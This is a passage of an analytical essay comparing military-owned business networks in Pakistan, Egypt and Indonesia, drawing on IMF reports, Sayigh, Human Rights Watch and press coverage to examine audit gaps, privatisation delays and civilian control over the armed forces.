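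The businesses also give officers second careers. Retired generals run the foundation and several of its companies, and a retired major general has been chief executive of FonGrow, its farming company. Such jobs and plots of land are worth a lot to officers who retire in their fifties. Senior commanders influence who gets them, so an officer who hopes for a good post has a reason to stay on good terms with the high command. This may affect civilian control more than the sums involved would suggest, because ministers don't hand out these rewards for loyalty to the army's leaders. Nobody outside the army has measured how much they change officers' behaviour.

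The foundation uses the remaining profits to buy more assets. In November 2026 it paid Rs6.55 billion for nearly 20 per cent of the company that operates the Pearl-Continental hotels, according to Daily Pakistan's *Fauji Foundation buys Nearly 20% Stake in Pearl-Continental Hotels Operator* (2026). That is more than a fifth of the maximum it could have received from Fauji Fertilizer's 2025 profit. A charity can defend such a purchase as a way to pay for future welfare, but the purchase also lets the business grow without anyone asking parliament for capital.

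It is unclear whether any of the profits pay for military operations. The listed companies' accounts show what they pay shareholders, but not how the foundations spend their share. The Frontier Works Organization differs because its engineers and machines are military assets. It helped build the Karakoram Highway to China, which has obvious military uses. When a civilian ministry hires it to build a motorway, the fee helps keep those engineers and machines available, although no cash goes to a combat unit.

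Siddiqa described another purpose in her interview with The Week. She said the army thinks it should have an industrial and business base to fall back on if politicians are bad and the economy collapses. On present figures, that base could not sustain more than half a million soldiers for long, but it might support officers and their dependants for some time.

### The army's defence of its businesses

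The army tells its critics that its businesses pay taxes, provide welfare that the state would otherwise have to fund, and are better run than state companies. The welfare is real and includes hospitals and schools. The other two claims are partly true.

Fauji Fertilizer and the other listed companies pay corporate income tax. But the totals that army spokesmen quote also include duties and sales taxes, much of which customers pay through higher prices. Pakistani tax law has at times exempted the foundations' own income because they are charities. Some of the help that critics mention, such as the cheap natural gas that Fauji Fertilizer received for many years, also went to its civilian competitors.

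Fauji Fertilizer is one of Pakistan's most profitable companies, but the Army Welfare Trust has done less well. Siddiqa reported that the trust asked the government for help with its debts in the early 2000s. In 2013 it sold its controlling stake in Askari Bank to a group of Fauji companies. If officers keep the benefits of a business that the government is expected to help in bad years, taxpayers carry part of its risk without sharing its profits.

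The army's claims to land are harder to defend. In 2022 the Islamabad High Court heard a case about a restaurant in the Margalla Hills, a national park above the capital. The army's veterinary and farms directorate had claimed the land and signed a lease with the restaurant. The court rejected the claim and held that the army had no power to go into business outside its own composition. Judges can therefore rule against the army over particular plots, but its larger businesses carried on.

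The Auditor General of Pakistan examines the accounts of state bodies, but in one case the army decided the punishment for a loss that civilian auditors had found. The auditors found that the National Logistics Cell, as the corporation was then called, had lost about Rs1.8 billion on the stock market between 2004 and 2008 after investing against government rules. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee pursued the matter. The army then recalled the retired generals involved to service so that it could deal with them under military law, and in 2015 it dismissed one and reprimanded another.

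The Fauji Foundation and the Army Welfare Trust are legally private, so they fall outside most of this scrutiny. Siddiqa recounts that the Fauji Foundation refused in 2005 to answer parliament's questions about the sale of a sugar mill. Private auditors check the listed companies, and shareholders can read the results. The parent organizations, which receive the dividends, are therefore more secretive than the companies that run the factories.

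The International Monetary Fund's *Pakistan Governance and Corruption Diagnostic Assessment* (2025) supports part of the critics' case. IMF staff, who wrote it at Pakistan's request, concluded that the most economically damaging corruption involves privileged entities with influence over key sectors, including state-owned and state-linked ones. They recommended that Pakistan make the Auditor General fully independent and end procurement preferences for state-owned enterprises, including rules that let ministries award them contracts directly. Ending direct awards would affect army-run contractors if they had to compete for each road contract.

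The IMF's summary and list of priority reforms do not mention the Fauji Foundation or the Army Welfare Trust, and most of the criticism applies to civilian bodies too. The criticism is evidence of weak oversight across the Pakistani state, and the military businesses are one part of that state. Even an independent Auditor General would have no automatic right to examine a private charity.

### The investment council and the farms

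The army's economic role widened in June 2023, when Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif's government created the Special Investment Facilitation Council (SIFC) to attract foreign investors and speed up approvals. The army chief sits on its apex committee, and its national coordinator is a serving officer. An investment law also allows exemptions from regulations. Officers therefore help decide which projects get favourable treatment, while the Fauji Foundation seeks investors for its own projects.

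Farming shows how the two roles overlap. *What's all the fuss about corporate farming?*, an article in the Pakistani business magazine *Profit*, reports that the army's land directorate asked the province of Punjab for 42,000 acres of state land in March 2023, as the first part of a request for more than a million acres. The army said it would only facilitate the project and take no benefit. At least 40 per cent of the revenue would go to the province and 20 per cent to agricultural research, and the rest would pay for later crops and expansion. The Lahore High Court struck down the transfer on 1 April, after petitioners argued that the army was exceeding its constitutional role and that a caretaker government could not make such an agreement. The province won on appeal in July.

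By then the SIFC had begun to promote similar farms, and FonGrow was managing its agricultural projects. FonGrow's chief executive told Profit that finding rupees was no problem because the project would "bring returns to Fauji Foundation". Those returns would break the army's promise to take no benefit unless the army and the foundation count as separate bodies. They are separate in law, but the difference is much smaller for a retired officer who works for FonGrow.

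The council has not produced the investment its founders hoped for. FonGrow's chief executive estimated that Gulf countries would invest $5–6 billion in farming over the first three to five years. But foreign direct investment across Pakistan fell 34 per cent in the year to June 2026, to $1.637 billion, according to central bank figures that El Hashimi cites. Many other things affect foreign investment, and it might have fallen further without the council.

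Outsiders can't easily check what the council gives away. The IMF asked the council to publish its first annual report, listing every concession and its estimated cost. According to Profit's *IMF urges Pakistan to publish SIFC's annual report*, the government had delayed the IMF's own assessment since August 2025 and released it in November because a loan payment of $1.2 billion depended on publication. The IMF could force the government to release an embarrassing report by withholding money, but Parliament, which approves the defence budget every year, has not used that power to get the foundations' accounts.

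### The airline, the Emirati deposit and the insurers

Three transactions in 2026 involved the Fauji group. The largest was the sale of Pakistan International Airlines, the loss-making national carrier. Fauji Fertilizer withdrew before the formal bids in December 2025, and a group of private companies led by Arif Habib Corporation won the auction with a bid of Rs135 billion for 75 per cent of the airline. The authorities then let Fauji Fertilizer join the winners. It now owns 33.9 per cent of PIA Equity Limited, the company formed to buy the airline, and is the largest shareholder, according to Zamir's *Fauji Fertilizer joins Arif Habib consortium's SPV for PIA privatization*. The buyers agreed to pay another Rs45 billion for the remaining 25 per cent of the airline.

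Geo News' *Govt hands over PIA control to new owner* (2026) reports that the government handed over control of the airline on 29 June 2026 and received Rs10 billion at the first closing, with a second closing due within twelve months. The Fauji Foundation owns about two-fifths of Fauji Fertilizer, so its indirect share of the airline is only around 14 per cent. The price does not look like a favour to the army, because private bidders had set it in an auction before Fauji Fertilizer returned to join the winner. But a company that can join the winner after an auction avoids the risk of losing. The deal also fits the observation, in a later Carnegie Endowment essay collection, that Pakistan's military has often regarded private business as an ally, while Egypt's sees it as a potential political challenger.

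The second transaction fell through. On 27 December 2025, Foreign Minister Ishaq Dar said the United Arab Emirates would take shares in the Fauji Foundation to settle $1 billion of Pakistan's debt by 31 March 2026, according to Zamir and Abbasi's *Pakistan says UAE to acquire shares in Fauji Foundation under economic cooperation*. The debt was money the Emirates had deposited with Pakistan's central bank. The swap would have been worth about as much as all the foundation's shares in Fauji Fertilizer and Mari Energies combined.

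It would also have used a private charity's property to settle a public debt. Either the state would have had to compensate the foundation, or veterans' assets would have paid the government's creditor. Dar did not say which in his announcement, as Zamir and Abbasi report it.

Instead, Pakistan repaid $1 billion to the Abu Dhabi Fund for Development on 23 April, completing its repayment of all $3.45 billion in Emirati deposits, according to Dawn's *Pakistan repays $3.45bn to UAE, confirms central bank* (2026). No deposit remained to convert into shares, so the plan lapsed whether or not anyone formally cancelled it. Accounts of the reason for the repayment differ. A senior official told Dawn that Pakistan repaid for the sake of "national dignity", while The News reported that the foreign ministry called it a routine transaction. Business Recorder's *Pakistan completes USD3.45bn UAE deposit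 repayment* says that the Emirates asked for the money back instead of extending the deposits again, and that a new $3 billion deposit from Saudi Arabia helped to cover it.

The smallest deal is the best evidence of who controls the foundations. On 28 August 2026 the Army Welfare Trust transferred 51 per cent of two insurers, Askari General Insurance and Askari Life Assurance, to the Fauji Foundation, according to Digital Pakistan's summary of the companies' stock exchange filings. The trust transferred the Askari General shares at carrying cost, their value in its books, which can be well above or below the market price. Both insurers told investors that the transfer was not an acquisition and did not materially change ultimate ownership.

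Formally, one charity had transferred majority control of two companies to another with a different legal form and governing committee. If ultimate control stayed the same, as the insurers told the stock exchange, the two charities are less separate than their legal forms suggest. The army can also move assets between them without a vote in parliament.

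## How did Egypt's armed forces build a business sector that outsiders cannot audit?

Egypt has kept outsiders from auditing its armed forces' companies with laws written for arms contracts, which officials now apply to petrol stations, bottled water and hotels. Most of these companies belong to the state, so public auditors would normally see their books. Pakistan's army, by contrast, keeps its largest businesses in private charities, which state auditors have no automatic right to inspect. Since December 2022 the IMF has lent Egypt money partly in return for a promise to sell some of the Egyptian military's companies. The loan programme ends this month, and Egypt has sold hardly any of them.

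### Three owners and their exemptions

Yezid Sayigh, a researcher at the Carnegie Middle East Center in Beirut, has done much of the mapping of Egypt's military economy. His *Throwing Down the Gauntlet* (2022) sorts the military companies by owner.

| Owner | Companies | Legal status | Particular advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Military Production | 20 | Public-sector companies under a government ministry | Exempt from a 25 per cent levy on public bodies' surpluses and from competitive hiring of senior managers |
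| Arab Organization for Industrialization | 14 | International organization, though Egypt has been its only owner since 1993 | Stands outside ordinary Egyptian company law |
| National Service Projects Organization (NSPO) | 62 | Part of the Defence Ministry, founded by presidential decree in 1979 | Uses conscript labour |

IMF staff compiled the numbers from the owners' websites for the *Arab Republic of Egypt 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025), which includes the fourth review of the loan programme. The counts in its annex add up to 96, although the same annex also gives a total of "roughly 80". The main text gives a total of 97 military companies, with 73 per cent (about 71 companies) in industry and 15 per cent in services. Some press accounts, such as Aref's *IMF vs. Egypt's Military Economic Empire*, report the percentage as a count of 73 companies. IMF staff could not tell whether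 all the companies on the websites still operate, or whether some appear twice. The government's database of 709 state companies excludes military companies.

All three owners share older privileges. A 1956 decree and a 1957 law exempted arms contracts and defence stores from civilian audit, taxes, customs duties and the usual financial rules. According to Sayigh, officials gradually extended these exemptions to all the military's sources of income. Later laws added relief from property and sales taxes. Civilian courts have no jurisdiction over the companies, so a private supplier depends on connections to collect an unpaid bill.

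Sources disagree about whether the armed forces still have their tax privileges. Egypt passed a law in 2023 to end exemptions for state bodies. Al Manassa's *El-Sisi ratifies law granting Future of Egypt Authority broad powers* (2026) reports that the law covered the armed forces, and that previously exempt bodies paid 67.4 billion Egyptian pounds in tax in 2024/25. But Sayigh maintains in *Egypt's Military Landlord Economy and its Limitations* (2026) that military entities remain exempt, and the IMF wrote only that the law covered "most" state-owned enterprises. The tax total doesn't show whether military companies paid, because it doesn't separate them from civilian ones.

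### Auditors, researchers and parliament

Egypt has two main audit agencies. The Administrative Monitoring Authority can investigate and arrest people, but military officers have run it since 1958, and a 2017 law restricted those powers to civilians. The Central Auditing Organization can legally examine any body that is at least a quarter state-owned. That should include most military companies, but IMF staff found almost no public information about their finances.

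The organization's civilian head, Hesham Geneina, said in April 2014 that the military, the police and other powerful state agencies had misappropriated about $3 billion in land deals. In 2015 President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi gave himself the power to dismiss the heads of independent oversight bodies, and he removed Geneina the following year. Since November 2021 it has also been a crime for anyone, including independent researchers, to collect statistics about the armed forces without the Defence Ministry's written consent. Sayigh points out that the wording is broad enough to cover a visiting IMF team.

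Parliament sees even less, because under Article 203 of the 2014 constitution the armed forces' budget appears in the state budget as a single figure. The National Defence Council, chaired by the president, discusses the details. Serving officers hold half of its fourteen seats, and two parliamentary committee chairs join it for the budget discussion.

Profits from the Egyptian military's companies go into special funds that military agencies control, not to the treasury. Legislators know how much the state gives the armed forces, but they can cut only the total defence budget, and they do not know how much other income the generals have to make up for a cut.

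### From surplus factories to land

The National Service Projects Organization (NSPO) dates from 1979, the year Egypt made peace with Israel. Its founding decree required it to relieve the state budget by making the armed forces financially independent, and to sell surplus goods on the local market. Hosni Mubarak, president from 1981 to 2011, encouraged this self-financing while defence spending shrank as a share of the economy. In 1982 a presidential decree set up the Armed Forces Land Projects Agency to sell land that the military no longer needed. The proceeds paid for replacement bases, bonuses and weapons.

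According to Sayigh, about three-quarters of the military's companies produce only civilian goods and services, including every one founded since 2013. Officials usually justified the factories and farms as a way to use spare capacity built for defence, which is now hard to sustain as an argument.

In July 2013 the armed forces removed President Mohamed Morsi. Sisi, who had been defence minister, won the presidency a year later. Sayigh finds that the number of military companies has more than doubled since 2013. But the IMF found that only a quarter of the NSPO's 62 companies were less than ten years old. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless the armed forces also bought many existing firms. The IMF lists military acquisitions in hotels, energy and steel in 2024 alone.

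The military's construction and land activities grew faster than its companies. Military agencies managed a quarter of publicly funded construction between 2013 and 2018, and between 28 and 38 per cent in the next two years. Private contractors do the building, while the agencies choose and supervise them and often keep control of the site.

The state owns about 95 per cent of Egypt's land, and the Defence Ministry can declare any part of the desert a strategic zone of military importance. Private investors may lease land in such a zone but can't buy it. The Cyprus Mail (2023) reported that in January 2023 Sisi gave the military a two-kilometre strip on either side of nearly 3,700 kilometres of planned highways. That is up to 14,800 square kilometres, an area larger than Lebanon. The military can charge for every petrol station and billboard on this land.

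Market share is a poor measure of the military's influence in Egypt's economy, because private hotels and quarries also need the Defence Ministry's permission to open. The government replies to its critics that private companies produce nearly 80 per cent of the country's output, and the military's share of most markets is small. Its share is largest in marble and granite, where it reaches 36 per cent, followed by cement and steel.

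### Why the reported profits mislead

The finance ministry has published some results for the companies of the Ministry of Military Production. In 2019/20, a quarter of them made a combined profit of 329 million pounds, another quarter lost 102.6 million, and the remaining half broke even. Their net profit was about 226 million pounds, or $14 million at the exchange rate then. Judged by this figure alone, military business in Egypt would seem insignificant.

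Much of the military's income never reaches a company's accounts. When a military agency manages a public building project, it keeps part of the budget as a fee. There is no official scale, but government and business insiders told Sayigh the fee ranges from 5 to 35 per cent. In October 2024 Sisi said the state had spent 10 trillion pounds on projects in his first decade. If military agencies managed a quarter of that and took only 5 per cent, they would have received 125 billion pounds, or 12.5 billion a year. That is more than fifty times the net profit of the ministry's companies. This is only an illustration, since nobody publishes the fees and some of the money must pay for engineers and offices.

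The military's income from land is just as hard to see. The Defence Ministry owns, through the NSPO and the Land Projects Agency, 51 per cent of the company developing the New Administrative Capital, a city east of Cairo. Civilian ministries that moved there pay the company rent, which the state budget lists as their office expenses, although the military shares in the income. Businesses that want to use desert land also face pressure to make "donations" to army funds, according to Sayigh's 2022 paper.

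No-bid contracts can let the military profit while the state loses money. Egypt's procurement law lets civilian ministers award contracts without competition only up to certain values, but sets no limit for the ministries of defence and military production. Suppose a hospital could buy equipment from a private importer for 100, but buys it for 120 from a military company that imports it for 110. The company reports a profit of 10, but the public has paid 20 too much. Sayigh finds that military companies often import the goods they have contracted to supply.

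Conscript labour raises the NSPO's reported profits, and outsiders cannot see what the conscripts cost because the defence budget is published as a single figure. The treasury also covers the losses of some military companies. Reported profits therefore make the companies look better run than they are, and they leave out much of what the armed forces earn.

### The companies that were always about to be sold

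Sisi has spoken in favour of selling shares in military companies since August 2018. In February 2020, the Defence Ministry and Egypt's sovereign wealth fund agreed to prepare ten NSPO companies for private owners. When the IMF approved a new loan in December 2022, the government went further by promising changes to the military companies, which *To Receive an IMF Loan, Egypt Pledges to End the Unique Status* (Sayigh 2023) describes. A new State Ownership Policy covered these companies along with civilian state firms.

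In February 2023 the prime minister, Mostafa Madbouly, named 32 companies in which the state would sell stakes, and later added three. Two of the 35 belonged to the NSPO: Wataniya, which runs petrol stations, and Safi, which bottles water. By the end of 2024 the government had sold shares in nine of the 35, but not in Wataniya or Safi.

On 11 December 2024 Madbouly promised to privatise ten state companies during 2025. The list again included Wataniya and Safi, as well as Silo Foods and Chillout, another petrol retailer. Two weeks later the IMF announced a preliminary agreement to release $1.2 billion. The Carnegie Endowment's *Aiding and Abetting Egypt's Behavior* (2025) calls the timing "probably more than a coincidence". After the money arrived in March 2025, Madbouly said the government would offer some military companies that year and "complete the rest in 2026", The Media Line reported.

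The IMF's next report, in March 2026, found that Egypt had made no significant sales of state assets in the previous two years, "while new military entities were created". EnterpriseAM's *Egypt faces 15 June deadline to meet divestment targets* quotes the passage and adds that five military companies were then waiting to be sold. The government expected $1.5 billion from four other sales by June. Even with $3.5 billion from a land sale to Qatar, the total would have fallen $1.5 billion short of the programme's original target.

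The sales caused another dispute in May 2026, when IMF staff were in Cairo for the seventh review. A source quoted by Al Manassa complained that conditions attached to the stock market listings could put investors off. The source still expected the IMF to approve the review, despite the fund's reservations about privatisation. The IMF completed the review on 30 July and released about $1.5 billion, plus $272 million from a separate climate facility, according to The New Arab's *IMF unlocks about $1.8 billion for Egypt after reviews*. The IMF again called for faster sales. Egypt's investment minister said that four state companies would list their shares before the middle of 2027, which is after the programme ends.

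Share offers in NSPO companies and the new capital's developer had repeatedly failed, and by July 2026 Sayigh could find only "a single, partial exception", reached in June. The IMF's full report on the review, published in August, found that income from privatisation had fallen sharply, according to Al Manassa's *IMF flags $9.7 B Egyptian financing gap as privatization revenue slumps* (2026).

The IMF had more leverage over Egypt's government than parliament did, because Egypt needed its money. But it paid out after the fourth review, the combined fifth and sixth, and the seventh, even though the promised sales of military-owned businesses had not taken place. When Egypt missed a budget target at the end of 2024 because it had sold nothing, the IMF waived the condition. The government had offered to pay down debt with $3 billion of expected foreign investment instead.

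Egypt also had other lenders and investors. In 2024 the United Arab Emirates agreed to invest $35 billion in Ras El-Hekma, a stretch of the Mediterranean coast. All the company sales between March 2022 and December 2024 raised $5.7 billion, about a sixth as much, so the government had little financial reason to confront its officers over a water-bottling company. Sayigh had warned in 2022 that the IMF could achieve little if the Gulf states, the United States and the European Union did not support its demands.

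### Resistant officers or a dependent president?

Officers have good reasons to block the sales, since a listed company must publish accounts and share its profits with outsiders. Sayigh suspects that the main obstacle may be the military's reluctance to give up its "cash cows". The president has publicly endorsed the sales for eight years, yet they have barely begun, which suggests that someone influential opposes them.

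The whole programme was slow, which weakens this explanation. Of the 35 companies on the government's list, 26 remained unsold at the end of 2024, and 24 of those had no military owner. If the government had picked the nine it sold at random, it would have left out both Wataniya and Safi about 55 per cent of the time. Their failure to sell therefore does not prove special resistance by the armed forces.

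Poor paperwork is another possible cause of the delay. Some military companies lack title deeds to their land and keep inconsistent books, so a buyer cannot easily work out what they are worth. This could explain a delay of two or three years, but it is a weaker explanation for eight, since the same government moved control of huge areas of land between agencies by decree.

Sisi may also have personal reasons to keep the companies. Sayigh describes him as dominant in the state but "wholly dependent" on the armed forces' support. Sayigh's earlier *The Second Republic* (2025) describes a "military guardianship" that secures his regime. Sisi's last permitted term ends in 2030, and he would need a constitutional amendment to run again. The companies provide senior officers with jobs and other rewards, so selling them would raise little money and lose him some goodwill among the people he most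 needs. Announcing a sale helps him with the IMF, and he can keep the officers content by not completing it.

The Future of Egypt Authority is the best evidence that Sisi can rearrange the military economy when he wants to. He created it in 2022 as part of the air force to farm reclaimed desert. It now manages about half of Egypt's cultivated land, buys the country's imported wheat and controls rice exports. It also took over desert farming, lakes and fisheries from the NSPO. If officers could veto the president's economic decisions, they would presumably have protected the NSPO. But the assets stayed within the armed forces, so officers as a group lost nothing.

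In July 2026 Sisi moved the Future of Egypt Authority from the Defence Ministry to the presidency, as Egyptian Streets' *El-Sisi Ratifies Law Restructuring Future of Egypt Authority* (2026) reports. The new law lets him transfer state property to the authority's investment fund without parliament's prior approval and decide how much of its money, if any, goes to the state budget. Opposition legislators won one concession, which requires the government to submit to parliament any decree that transfers land within the authority's development zones. Outsiders still cannot sue to cancel the authority's contracts unless a court has convicted one of the parties of a crime involving public funds.

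The authority is now formally civilian, but its accounts are as closed as before. The presidency's website put the cost of preparing a million feddans (about 420,000 hectares) of desert under the authority's management at 8 billion pounds, while Sisi has said 200–250 billion for the same area. No published audit shows which figure is closer to the actual cost. An IMF official said in July that the fund was still assessing whether the law was consistent with Egypt's promise to reduce the state's role.

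Sisi's dependence on the officers explains both the stalled sales and the new military ventures, whereas their resistance explains only the stalled sales. The two explanations overlap, because a president needs to keep officers content only if they could make trouble for him. If Sisi ordered a sale and the Defence Ministry refused to carry it out, that would point to resistance, but there is no public record of this happening.

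Egypt only partly fits Valenzuela's definition of a reserved domain, in which the military prevents elected officials from controlling a policy they want to control. Egypt's parliament has no control over military finance, but the president, a retired field marshal, helps to run it. The military's off-budget income has made the president and the officers jointly independent of parliament, but there is much less evidence that it has made the officers independent of the president.

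The IMF's *Arab Republic of Egypt Fifth and Sixth Reviews Under the Extended Arrangement* (2026) extended the loan programme to 15 December 2026. The final review is due before then, and about $1.8 billion depends on it. Talks on a new programme had not begun by the end of July, and Sisi has signalled that he doesn't want one. If the government lists Wataniya or Safi in 2027, after the IMF has stopped paying for reform, that will be better evidence that Sisi wanted the sales than any announcement he made during the programme.

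## Why did Indonesia's ban on military business not settle the matter?

In 2004 Indonesia's parliament banned soldiers from doing business and gave the government five years to take over every business the armed forces owned. Five days before the deadline, the president signed a decree that let the armed forces keep almost all of them. Soldiers are still banned from doing business, but the government has since given the army a growing role in farming, state companies and village cooperatives. A draft regulation leaked in 2026 would also let the armed forces take money from outside the state budget.

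### How units paid their own way

The Indonesian armed forces, now called the TNI, began raising their own money during the war of independence against the Netherlands, when some units smuggled goods to pay for the fighting. According to Human Rights Watch's *Military Finance in Indonesia*, a chapter of its report *Too High a Price* (2006), official budgets stayed low in the 1950s and commanders partnered with local businesspeople. Late in that decade the military took over Dutch companies under martial law, and President Sukarno then formally put senior officers in charge of them.

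Suharto, the general who ruled from 1967 to 1998, had raised money this way as a commander in Central Java. Under his doctrine of *dwifungsi*, or dual function, the armed forces had a political role as well as a military one. The army had posts alongside each level of the civilian administration down to the village, so officers almost everywhere could help or obstruct a business. Private partners usually ran the companies, while officers obtained the licences, logging concessions and state contracts.

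The military's formal businesses belonged to foundations and cooperatives. The services set up the foundations in the 1960s with government money to provide housing and schooling for soldiers' families. Human Rights Watch's *An Anatomy of Military Economic Activity* describes how the foundations soon bought companies and how private investors gave them stakes known as "goodwill shares". The cooperatives began by selling cheap rice to soldiers and later owned stakes in hotels and a cargo company.

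Some of these businesses were very large. In 1967 the government gave Yamaker, a military-owned company, logging rights over more than a million hectares along the Malaysian border. The government cancelled the rights in 1999 after investigators exposed timber smuggling on a huge scale. The state company that took over the forest then worked with an army cooperative that was logging there.

Local units also sold protection. A commander would assign soldiers to guard a company, collect a fee and send part of it to his superiors. An Indonesian human rights group found that several businesses in one area of West Java paid the local battalion every month and that the soldiers divided the money by rank. A retired officer quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Obstacles to Reform* said people took it for granted that a successful commander could find money for his unit's welfare.

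### Did the budget cover only a third of the army's needs?

Officers defended their businesses by arguing that the state did not give them enough to live on. Different speakers claimed that the official budget covered a third, half or three-quarters of the military's minimum needs. Many publications put the share at 25–30 per cent, which could easily lead readers to conclude that business paid for the rest. Human Rights Watch traced that figure to the 1970s and found that it no longer seemed accurate.

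*Out of Business and On Budget* (Rieffel and Pramodhawardani, 2007) disputed the common belief that most of the military's money came from business, according to a summary of the same title by USINDO, the book's co-publisher. The estimates that Human Rights Watch collected show how people could hold such different beliefs.

| Estimate | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 25–30 per cent | 1970s, though often repeated later | Share of the military's needs that the budget covered |
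| 46 per cent | 2005 | Share of actual spending that the budget covered, according to the defence minister |
| $348 million | 1998/99 | Turnover of 88 military businesses |
| About 1 per cent | 2000 | Foundations' contribution, compared with the military budget |
| $28.5 million | 2007 | Profit of all foundations and cooperatives |

Much of the confusion comes from treating needs as spending. Suppose an army says it needs 100, parliament grants 30 and its businesses earn 3. The army spends 33 and does without the other 67. The budget covers 30 per cent of its stated needs but 91 per cent of its spending. Indonesia's military had worked out its needs without proper strategic planning, and it had an incentive to exaggerate them. The 46 per cent figure refers to spending, but Human Rights Watch suspected that the minister, Juwono Sudarsono, had misspoken, because he and other officials usually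 talked about needs.

Turnover is also misleading, because private partners owned large parts of many military companies and some companies lost money. The main army foundation's businesses together lost about $1 million in 2000. In 2007 the foundations and cooperatives together made a profit of 268 billion rupiah, about 0.9 per cent of the official budget of 29.5 trillion rupiah. Some of that profit never reached the troops.

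The government also spent a good deal on the military outside the defence budget. In 2003 it used loans backed by export credits to buy $448 million of weapons, equal to more than a fifth of that year's military budget of about $2 billion. An emergency reserve funded operations in the rebellious province of Aceh, and local governments hid payments to the army under headings such as "stability funds". Part of the supposed gap was therefore public money that the usual comparison left out.

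The low estimates also have a large gap, because they cover only registered businesses. No reliable figures exist for protection payments, illegal logging or smuggling. Human Rights Watch and Rieffel and Pramodhawardani give good reason to doubt that income from military companies covered the army's basic needs, but the army's total income from outside the budget could have been several times what the companies earned.

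The underfunding argument was partly right. Indonesia's declared military spending was 1.1 per cent of GDP in 2004, against an average of 2.26 per cent in other Southeast Asian countries. But company profits did little to close that gap, and senior officers took much of the money. An audit in 2000 found that a former head of Kostrad, the army's strategic reserve, had withdrawn at least $19.2 million from an airline that the Kostrad foundation owned. He returned part of it and denied corruption. Fellow officers soon arranged the removal of the general who had ordered the audit.

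Human Rights Watch's *Indonesia military business threatens human rights* (2006) quotes Lisa Misol, who wrote *Too High a Price*, as saying of the military that "because the government doesn't control the purse-strings, it can't really control them". Her claim is hard to reconcile with company profits of about 1 per cent of the budget, which could not have protected the TNI as a whole from a serious cut. It is more convincing for a single battalion, because a commander who collected protection money each month could spend it without asking anyone in Jakarta. There are persistent reports that such funds helped to form militias.

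### The 2004 law and the 2009 decree

An earlier Indonesian ban, issued in 1974, barred officers from owning or managing private companies but let them work for companies that non-profit institutions had set up. Military foundations were non-profit institutions, so military businesses grew under them.

The 2004 armed forces law was stricter. Article 39 bans soldiers from business activities, and Article 76 gave the government until October 2009 to take over every business the military owned and operated, "both directly and indirectly". Military leaders did not openly resist. Many of their companies were in debt, and in April 2005 the TNI's commander promised that the military would leave business within two years.

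The law did not define a military business or set a penalty for missing the deadline, and it left the procedure to a presidential decree. President Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono, a retired general, took five years to issue one. Officials spent much of that time counting the military's businesses. The TNI first reported 219 foundations, companies and cooperatives, then raised the number to more than 1,500 business units, many of them tiny. Meanwhile, the army sold its stake in a bank for $12.1 million without telling the officials in charge of the transfer, and Kostrad sold its airline.

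Sudarsono, a civilian who had criticised military business, argued that the defence budget had to rise before the TNI gave up its companies. The budget did rise by Rp4.1 trillion between 2007 and 2009, about fifteen times the yearly profit of the foundations and cooperatives. Chile later replaced its copper levy with budget money, and Indonesia could have replaced its military's company profits at far less cost.

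The decree finally came on 11 October 2009. According to Human Rights Watch's *Unkept Promise* (2010), it and the regulations that followed treated three kinds of income differently:

- The government would take over companies that the TNI owned directly. Officials admitted that there had been none for years.
- Foundations and cooperatives would keep their businesses but "restructure" them to comply with existing rules, such as a limit on business holdings of 25 per cent of a foundation's assets.
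- Income from renting out state land and buildings would go to the treasury.

Heiduk (2015), in *The Military and Security Sector Reform in Southeast Asia*, writes that Indonesia nationalised the directly owned businesses in 2009. If the officials were right, there were none to nationalise. At the end of 2007 the TNI had 23 foundations, more than 1,000 cooperatives and 55 companies, and the decree transferred none of them to civilian owners. It did improve some rules by requiring the defence minister to approve any sale of foundation or cooperative assets and by allowing foundations to pay officers only salaries or fees. But the team that oversaw the changes had no deadline, and officers held at least five of its nine seats.

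The government left these businesses out because it accepted the TNI's argument that foundations were private and cooperatives belonged to their members. Pakistan's Fauji Foundation has similar legal protection. But the state had provided the Indonesian foundations' original funds, and a retired general told Human Rights Watch that the military command "feels they own the foundation". Officers had custody of the companies, whoever legally owned them. The reform did not cover protection payments or illegal businesses because officials considered these outside the scope of their work.

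Military foundations also used their legal status to avoid state audits. The IMF had used its loans after the 1997–98 financial crisis to press for an audit of the foundations, and the state audit agency carried out a limited one in 2000. The IMF then supported a new law on foundations, which passed in 2001. Military foundations used a clause in it to argue that only private auditors could examine their books, and the state audits stopped.

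Heiduk attributes the weak reform to politicians who, under Yudhoyono and his predecessor, courted generals for help in elections and let the military decide how far and how fast to change. This explanation fits the delay better than a shortage of money does, because the profits would have cost so little to replace. Years later the military still had a large network of businesses, according to the World Peace Foundation's *Corruption in the Indonesian arms business* (2017), and the national anticorruption commission could not investigate military corruption directly.

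### The attempt to lift the ban

In July 2024 the military tried to remove the ban on soldiers doing business. Admiral Kresno Buntoro, the head of its legal agency, told a public hearing that his wife had a small shop at home and that he could be punished for taking her to buy supplies. In Indoleft's *Armed employers* (2025), Made Supriatma, a researcher on the military, replies that a sergeant who sells satay after work is not using his rank, but asks whether the same is true of a colonel with 40 hectares of oil palm.

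In a statement published in Indoleft's *House must end TNI Law deliberations that will revive dwi-fungsi* (2025), civil society groups rejected the old argument that underfunding justified military business. They said that if soldiers were badly paid, the state should pay them more instead of sending them out to earn a living.

In March 2025, parliament passed a revised military law that kept the ban but let active officers serve in more civilian institutions. JURIST's *Indonesia expands military role in civilian affairs amid protests* (2025) reports that the number of these institutions rose from 10 to 14 and now includes the Attorney General's Office. A monitoring group had already counted at least 2,569 officers in civilian posts before the revision, some outside the legal framework, according to BenarNews' *Why proposed revisions to Indonesia’s military law alarm democracy activists*.

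The revision also changed who sets the rules for "military operations other than war", a category that includes many domestic tasks. Under the text from Indonesia's House of Representatives (DPR, 2025), the government can regulate almost all of these operations without a new law. Both the army's work on village cooperatives and the disputed draft on funding depend on this category.

### Agrinas, the village cooperatives and the draft regulation

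President Prabowo Subianto, a former general who took office in October 2024, wants 80,000 "Red-and-White" village cooperatives by the end of 2026. Agrinas Pangan Nusantara, the state-owned company in charge of developing them, has brought in the army to help. The army's spokesman, Donny Pramono, told the magazine Tempo that the soldiers were there to keep the work on schedule and were not taking over a civilian role. In Tempo's *Brig. Gen. Donny Pramono* (2026), he cites the armed forces law and a presidential instruction as the legal basis.

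Much of the money comes from village development funds. In February 2026 the finance minister ordered that 58 per cent of these funds go to the cooperatives, according to EUSEE's *Reallocation of village funds and political appointments signal decreasing transparency*. Village heads and local governments used to distribute this money, but the cooperatives answer to a national hierarchy that has not disclosed its budget plans.

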